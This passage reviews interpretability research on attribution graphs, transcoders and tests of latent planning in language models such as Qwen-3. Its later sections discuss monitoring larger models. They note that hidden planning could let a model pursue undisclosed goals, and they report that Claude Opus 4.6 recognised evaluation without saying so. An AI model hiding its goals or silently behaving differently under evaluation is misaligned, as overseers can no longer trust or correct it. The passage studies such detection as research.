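Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen call attribution graphs "execution traces", meaning records of a single run. A graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but not directly how it computes x + y. It can show the steps from Dallas to Austin, but not how the model stores facts in general. These limits arise because the algorithm takes its error terms, attention patterns and feature activations from one prompt.

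By default, a graph also leaves out all inactive features, even when their inactivity matters. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features, which other features suppress when a question is about someone well known. Ameisen and colleagues found this by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented "Michael Batkin" and looking at features active on at least one of them. The graph for Michael Jordan alone would not have shown the suppressed features.

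It is hard to remedy this by comparing more prompts, because features are often too specific to match up. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features seemed to become even more specific as the transcoders got larger. Two graphs can therefore look different even when the model is doing much the same thing.

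For addition, Ameisen and colleagues could go further by running Claude 3.5 Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and examining the weights between features, which do not depend on the prompt. Some features, including the "6 plus 9" feature they had at first mislabelled, worked like entries in a lookup table. Others tracked the rough size of the sum, and the model combined the two kinds of information to reach an answer.

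Even this general picture may partly reflect the transcoder. Kantamneni and Tegmark had found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix. A number's size determines how far along the helix it lies, and its remainder after division by numbers such as 10 or 100 determines its angle. A model can then add numbers by combining their angles, much like adding hours on a clock. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that attribution graphs do not seem to recover this structure. They explain that transcoders are trained to preserve information but not geometry, so a transcoder can "shatter" a continuous shape into many separate features.

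Ameisen and colleagues see less of a conflict. They describe the features as essentially high- and low-precision versions of the clock method, and point out that some important ones, such as features for sums starting with 95, do not fit the helix account. The lookup tables may therefore describe part of the computation reasonably well, but someone who saw only the graphs would probably not guess that the numbers lay on a helix.

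### Two accounts of greater-than

The greater-than task allows a more direct comparison, because Hanna, Liu and Variengien found their 2023 circuit without transcoders. They reported that on prompts like "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", certain MLP neurons together suppress years before the starting year and promote years after it. These neurons show the same pattern across many starting years.

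Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features on the same model and made an attribution graph for the 1711 prompt. The researchers picked out the features with the most influence on the likeliest answers, then measured what each one did across about 100 starting years. Some of the results looked quite different from the 2023 neurons:

| Starting years that activate the feature | Effect on the predicted year |
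|---|---|
| Nearly all | Promotes high numbers, especially above 60 |
| 06 to 14 | Promotes roughly 10 to 30, suppresses higher numbers |
| 11 only | Promotes numbers around 11 |
| Below 27 | Promotes low numbers, suppresses higher ones |
| Odd years | Promotes even numbers, suppresses odd ones |

The feature in the first row hardly depends on the starting year, and would promote 62 even after 1790. The feature that promotes low numbers seems to work against the task. The feature for odd and even numbers was most active just before the second half of contrasts such as "pros and cons", so Goodfire suggests that it represents opposites more generally.

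Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen think the narrow features are probably a consequence of training transcoders to be sparse. Goodfire suggests the picture may also be untidy because it chose its features from a single prompt, whereas the 2023 researchers combined results from many, which might have filtered out distracting features. The comparison changed both the use of transcoders and the number of prompts, so it cannot separate the two explanations. Choosing transcoder features across all the starting years would help separate them.

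The measurements cover each feature's effect in isolation, and they do not always match the texts that activate it most. The feature that responded only to 11 in the test was active before many other small numbers in ordinary text. Goodfire could not explain the mismatch, but notes that the measure was designed for ordinary transformers and may not suit features that write to several layers.

### Right output, wrong steps

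The shortcuts that a cross-layer transcoder took in the toy model of Boolean logic may also occur in real models. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* gives a reason to expect this. Once a feature is active, writing to more layers adds little to the sparsity penalty, so training favours doing as much as possible in the early layers.

The researchers, who thank Hanna for feedback, tested this on Gemma-2 2B with the cross-layer transcoders that Hanna and Piotrowski had trained. Nearly all of the features' contribution to the top prediction came from layers 0 and 1. With per-layer transcoders, the contribution built up roughly evenly across layers. The researchers call this indirect evidence because nobody knows the true circuits in such a model.

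If cross-layer transcoders skip steps, the replacement score is harder to interpret. A shorter path has fewer places where errors can enter, so a transcoder that leaves out real steps may score higher than one that keeps them.

One reader of *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* objected that such unfaithfulness only matters if it causes wrong predictions about unfamiliar inputs. The researchers replied that two circuits can agree on every input and still work differently, just as there are several correct ways to multiply. Who is right depends on what the graph is for. A missing step may not matter to someone who wants to predict a model's answers, but it matters a lot to someone checking whether the model did the calculation it wrote down.

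Ameisen and colleagues ran a broader test by making the same change in the local replacement model and the original, then comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. But the normalised squared error was already about 0.4, and the differences grew over later layers. The errors were much larger in the effects' sizes than in their directions, especially with larger transcoders. A graph is therefore a better guide to what a feature does in nearby layers than to how strongly it affects something many layers later.

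### Labelling by hand and the one-quarter estimate

Hanna and colleagues describe labelling features and grouping them into supernodes as "highly manual" work. They also write that it is "still unknown" how to combine circuits from several prompts into one account of a task. An account based on hundreds of prompts would need far more labelling than people can do by hand.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) report in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that a trained person can sometimes spot the key mechanisms in a single prompt's graph in under ten minutes, and usually has the overall picture within one to two hours. Testing that picture can take longer. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) presents a way to group and label features with less human work, by running them on test prompts and clustering them. The replacement score does not measure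 whether such groups make sense, because it depends on which nodes a researcher keeps and not on how they are grouped or labelled.

Even skilled researchers find many attribution graphs unhelpful. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This estimate is rough because they chose the prompts and judged for themselves what counted as satisfying. They also studied Claude 3.5 Haiku with a 30-million-feature transcoder, so the rate may be quite different for the small open models that circuit-tracer supports. Hanna and co-authors gave no comparable figure for those models.

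Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues published only case studies in which the method succeeded, and they say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They write that if someone used the method to check a model for dangerous behaviour and found none, this would be only very modest evidence that the model was safe, because the method could easily have missed the problem.

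## 2026: testing whether models plan ahead

Hanna's fellowship proposal had named planning as a question that feature circuits might help answer. Hanna and Ameisen studied it in Qwen-3 models, in a paper that ICLR, a machine-learning conference, accepted in January 2026. They asked whether a model can choose a later word in advance and then choose the words leading up to it to fit. They call this latent planning because the model does not write the plan down. A model that could do this well might pursue a hidden goal without revealing it in its written reasoning.

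The best earlier evidence came from a closed model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Anthropic's researchers found "rabbit" features active before the second line began. When they suppressed these features, the model ended that line with "habit" much more often and also changed its earlier words.

### A definition with two conditions

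Under Hanna and Ameisen's definition, a model that has read n tokens is planning if it has an internal representation of a word or concept t that meets two conditions:

1. Forward planning: the representation causes the model to produce t at position n + k, where k > 1.
2. Backward planning: the representation also causes the model to produce earlier words that prepare for t.

The second condition is much harder to meet. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent Austin when it processes "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from producing "Austin" later. This would be forward planning, but "is" would follow "Texas" whatever the capital was, so the model has probably not planned backward.

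Most earlier studies used a weaker test, in which researchers tried to decode a future word from a model's activations, often with a probe, and took success as evidence of planning. Hanna and Ameisen object that if a model always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could predict many of its future tokens even though the task requires no planning. Probes can also decode information that a model never uses, as Hanna had found with BERT.

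To test this, they repeated an experiment by Dong and colleagues, who had used probes to predict what a model would write in a story. Hanna and Ameisen gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for another sentence that introduced a new animal. They then trained a probe to predict the animal from the activations at the prompt's last token. The probe worked fairly well on some models. Its F1 score, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.6 to 0.7 for Llama-3 8B and close to 0.6 for Qwen-3 8B and 32B (B means billion parameters). It scored below 0.5 on the other models.

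Next, they replaced all the activations at that token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal, a technique called patching. If the decoded information determined the choice, the model should have switched to the second animal. It switched in under 10% of cases, and most of the time the animal did not change.

This shows that the probe's success was poor evidence of planning, though it does not rule out a plan stored elsewhere. The patch changed only one position, so the model could still draw on the rest of the prompt, and Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge that they might have needed to alter several features at once. They also point out that the stories do little to set up the animal. One model introduced "a small, curious fox", but those adjectives could describe many other animals.

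### Choosing between "a" and "an"

The choice between "a" and "an" allows a simple test of backward planning because it depends on the word that follows. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should output "an" only if it already predicts that a word like "accountant" will follow. Hanna and Ameisen built a dataset of such descriptions, covering 108 professions and 350 other nouns. They made similar tests for "is" and "are", where the verb depends on the result of a subtraction, and for the Spanish articles "el" and "la", which depend on a noun's gender.

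They measured recall, which is how often the model chose a given form when the example required it. Overall accuracy would have been misleading because 353 of the 458 English nouns take "a", so a model that always chose "a" would be right 77% of the time.

| Task | Examples | Recall of the rarer form |
|---|---|---|
| a / an | 458 | "an": zero at 0.6B and 1.7B, above 0.8 at 14B |
| is / are | 360 | "is": just below chance at 4B, perfect from 8B |
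| el / la | 411 | "la": improves with size but never exceeds 0.6 |

On the subtraction task, the small models could work out the answer but did not use it to choose the verb. They gave the right number even after the wrong verb, producing phrases like "there are 1 dog", so their failures were not simply due to a lack of knowledge.

The attribution graphs suggested how the larger models succeed. In the 14B model, "accountant" features were active on the word "is". They fed into features that promote saying "accountant", which activated features that promote "an". The 4B and 8B models had similar features, but far fewer were active when the models failed than when they succeeded.

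To test this account, Hanna and Ameisen identified each example's planning features automatically. They counted a feature if it was active at the last position and either promoted the planned word or had that word in at least five of its ten most activating texts. They set these features to zero where the model had been right and multiplied them by five where it had been wrong. Zeroing made the correct article less likely and boosting made it much more likely, but almost only when the correct article was "an". The features seem to matter most when the model has to go against its usual choice.

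They repeated this with the same number of randomly chosen features active at the same position. Zeroing these occasionally did harm, but boosting them did not help.

A further control tested whether planning was needed. The "accountant" features might promote "an" directly, because their decoder vectors point partly in its direction. Hanna and Ameisen froze the model's other features so that only direct effects remained. Zeroing the "accountant" features then did less damage, and boosting them hurt as often as it helped. Most of the effect therefore runs through intermediate features, as the graphs had indicated.

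The model might also be treating "an accountant" as one long word. Hanna and Ameisen reply that this is much less plausible for "is 1 dog", where they found similar planning. Together, these tests make a good case for backward planning, though over a distance of only one word. The planning features also accounted for only a small part of the influence on the output. Much of the rest probably came from features that make an article more likely without determining which one.

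When Hanna and Ameisen boosted the same features in ordinary stories, the models often produced the planned word but rarely put "a" or "an" before it. They take this as further evidence that the features do not promote the articles directly. It could also mean that the planned word affects the article only when the prompt already calls for an article.

### When features are missing

On the subtraction task, features for the number 1 were common and those for 2 and 3 somewhat less so, but larger numbers often had none. Hanna and Ameisen could not tell whether the model has special representations for small numbers or whether the transcoders missed those for larger ones.

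Few planning features appeared in the Spanish task, and changing them had little effect. They responded to the English word for the noun, which has no grammatical gender. Hanna and Ameisen think Qwen-3 may be weaker in Spanish, and its poor recall of "la" supports this. But the graphs would also show few planning features if the transcoders had missed Spanish features.

A small experiment in Chinese shows how interventions can reveal a missing feature. Chinese puts a measure word between a number and a noun, like "loaf" in "one loaf of bread". In ten test sentences, the graphs contained features for planned nouns such as "bird" and "painting", but often no feature for the specific measure word. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced one sentence's planning features with another's, the model produced the other sentence's measure word about 20% of the time in the smallest model and up to 52.2% in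 larger ones.

Blocking indirect effects made the intervention only about half as effective, so part of the influence must have passed through later MLPs, even where the transcoders had found no feature to carry it. The sample is tiny, but the same comparison could be used on other graphs that seem to lack a step.

### Rhyming couplets

Hanna and Ameisen used rhyming couplets to test planning over a longer distance. They had Qwen-3 32B write 985 first lines on 43 topics and asked each model to complete the couplets. The 14B model rhymed about 60% of the time, or about 80% counting pairs such as "craze" and "page" that share only a vowel sound.

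They then made graphs for up to 100 successful couplets per model. In one couplet, the 14B model follows "Fury burns where calm once stayed" with "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". The model seems to start the second line with little planning. Towards the end of that line, "near end of line" features become active and make the model attend back to the end of the first line, which "end of line" features mark. Attention then brings over features for the rhyming sound, which lead to "laid".

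The graphs could not confirm the part about attention, because they take attention patterns as given. Hanna and Ameisen therefore changed the features inside the model and watched what it wrote. These are the results for models larger than 0.6B:

| Features | Position | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of line | Early in line 2 | × 5 | The line ends too soon |
| End of line | After the rhyme in line 2 | × −5 | The line keeps going |
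| End of line | End of line 1 | × −5 | Under 20% of couplets rhyme |
| Near end of line | Early in line 2 | × 5 | A rhyme comes over two tokens early |
| Near end of line | Throughout line 2 | × −5 | Under 20% of couplets rhyme |

All of these couplets rhymed before the intervention. Fewer rhymed afterward, but Hanna and Ameisen saw no loss of fluency. To check that attention was responsible, they found the five heads whose attention to the end of the first line fell most when they suppressed the "near end of line" features. They then redirected only that attention to the start-of-text token. Rhyming fell well below 100%, but stayed 20 to 30 percentage points higher than when they suppressed the features. These heads therefore seem to explain part of the effect, though a comparison with five random heads would make the result more convincing.

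### Did the models prepare for the rhyme?

Hanna and Ameisen next tried to change the planned rhyme. At the end of the first line, they multiplied the original rhyme features by −3 and added another couplet's rhyme features at seven times their usual strength. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, or up to 60% if shared vowels are counted. This is evidence of forward planning, and the true effect may be stronger, because their rule for finding rhyme features missed many.

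They found little sign of backward planning. They removed the last word from both the original second line and the altered one, then steered the model towards the new rhyme as it supplied a new last word. If the altered line had prepared for that rhyme, the model should have produced it more often after that line. It produced the rhyme about as often after either line, even though the intervention had changed the words before the rhyme, and in the 8B and 14B models had changed them more than random sampling did.

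Some couplets showed signs of planning over a few words. For example, a "night" feature was active before the model wrote "in the night". When Hanna and Ameisen boosted features like this in ordinary stories, the models sometimes produced natural phrases such as "a recurring dream". But even in the 14B model, only 10% of the outputs were coherent and contained the target word in wording adapted to fit it.

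### What Hanna and Ameisen conclude

Hanna and Ameisen conclude that planning improves with scale and that forward planning develops first, but that even the 14B model rarely plans several tokens ahead. Models also seem to learn planning piecemeal, since they use different circuits for articles and couplets. One possible reason is that ordinary training gives a model little incentive to plan. If it wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", training still supplies the correct "an" before the model predicts the next word. Reinforcement learning, in which a model continues from its own output, may create more pressure to plan.

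They write that these abilities "merit monitoring as models grow", but that using feature circuits to monitor them remains a major technical challenge. Few researchers have studied circuits in open models above 8B, and there are few open transcoders for large models. This also limited the study to one model family, so its results may reflect something particular to Qwen-3.

Another problem is where to start the graph. The algorithm normally works backwards from a possible next token, which is enough if the plan leads to a single revealing answer, but a hidden goal may never produce such a token. Hanna and Ameisen suggest, but do not try, starting from a direction in the model's activations that represents a broader action, such as refusing a request. Researchers could find one with a probe, or by comparing average activations when the model does and does not take the action. The paper's own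 argument about probes implies that they would then need to show that the direction affects behaviour.

### Later tests of rhyme planning

Hanna does not appear to have published anything on planning or attribution graphs since the April 2026 announcement with Lin and Chanin. Hanna's other 2026 paper, *Are Formal and Functional Linguistic Mechanisms Dissociated in Language Models?*, written with Belinkov and Pezzelle, uses circuits to compare tasks that test the rules of language with tasks that test its use.

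In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) studied rhyme planning without transcoders. They tested 23 open models with 1B to 32B parameters and reached a more positive conclusion than Hanna and Ameisen. They subtracted the average activations for first lines with one rhyme from those for first lines with another, then added the difference at a single token. The models then usually produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed. In one example, the intervention changed Gemma 2 9B's output from "where true joy will sing" to "bathed in a golden light".

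To look for backward planning, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had each model supply a new last word. All 23 models produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the remaining words must have favoured that rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen's test kept the first line and continued to steer the model, which could have hidden a small effect of the wording. Their intervention also changed only the rhyme features they could identify. These differences may explain much of the disagreement.

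Maar and colleagues also steered models towards particular answers to questions, and in every model the balance of "a" and "an" shifted to match. This is a weaker test than requiring the correct article each time. The difference between questions answered with "an eye" and those answered with "a heart" could also encode the article itself, a possibility that Hanna and Ameisen's control for direct effects was designed to rule out.

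Ma and Rui's *Where's the Plan?* (2026) supports the argument that decoding is not enough. They tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70B parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break between the two lines could predict the rhyme. But when they patched the line break with activations from a prompt with a different rhyme, only Gemma-3 27B changed its rhyme often, in 67% of outputs. No other model exceeded 7%. In Qwen3 32B, patching the last word of the first line changed the rhyme 76% of the time, compared with 1% at the line break.

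Ma and Rui traced the Gemma result to five attention heads that carry the rhyme from the last word to the line break. They used only five pairs of prompts, but Maar and colleagues had also found strong effects at the line break in only two of the model sizes they tested, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

These results fit Hanna and Ameisen's account, in which Qwen-3 looks back at the first line when producing a rhyme. They also make the evidence for forward planning harder to interpret, because a rhyme feature on the last word of the first line may represent that word's sound, which the model can retrieve later without having selected a rhyming word in advance.

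### Circuits without transcoders

The shortage of transcoders would matter less if researchers could build readable circuits from the model's own neurons. Aryaman Arora and colleagues first posted *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* in November 2025, and Hanna and Ameisen mention it as a possible way to compare model families. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons were enough to account almost completely for the choice between singular and plural verbs. Arora and colleagues made this possible by measuring activity inside each MLP instead of at its output and by using a more accurate method to estimate each neuron's influence.

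They also repeated the Dallas test on the chat version of the model. Their method found 257 influential neurons, and they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. Suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name other state capitals. On most of 50 similar questions, changing a single neuron associated with capitals switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

Because these circuits use the model's own neurons, they have no transcoder errors. But the method still freezes attention patterns, so it would not explain how Qwen-3 finds its rhyme. Arora and colleagues also say that a reasonably complete circuit contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

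Researchers disagree about whether individual neurons are readable enough. Much of the case for transcoders rests on neurons responding to several unrelated concepts. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the output instead of what activates them, and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. Cammarata goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* and proposes, as a working hypothesis, that most neurons are understandable even in models with trillions of parameters.

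### Monitoring larger models

Hanna and Ameisen found little complex planning, but the models they studied are far smaller than today's leading systems, so the result is weak evidence about those systems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This is one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to explain models completely towards detecting misaligned behaviour that the models do not put into words.

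Ameisen has since worked on a tool for this that does not require transcoders. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe a model's activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where the model recognised it was being evaluated but did not say so. The team checked such findings with other methods and released versions of the tool for popular open models. The descriptions are much easier to read than an attribution graph, but, as with a probe, finding a future word in one would not show that the model is using that word to plan.
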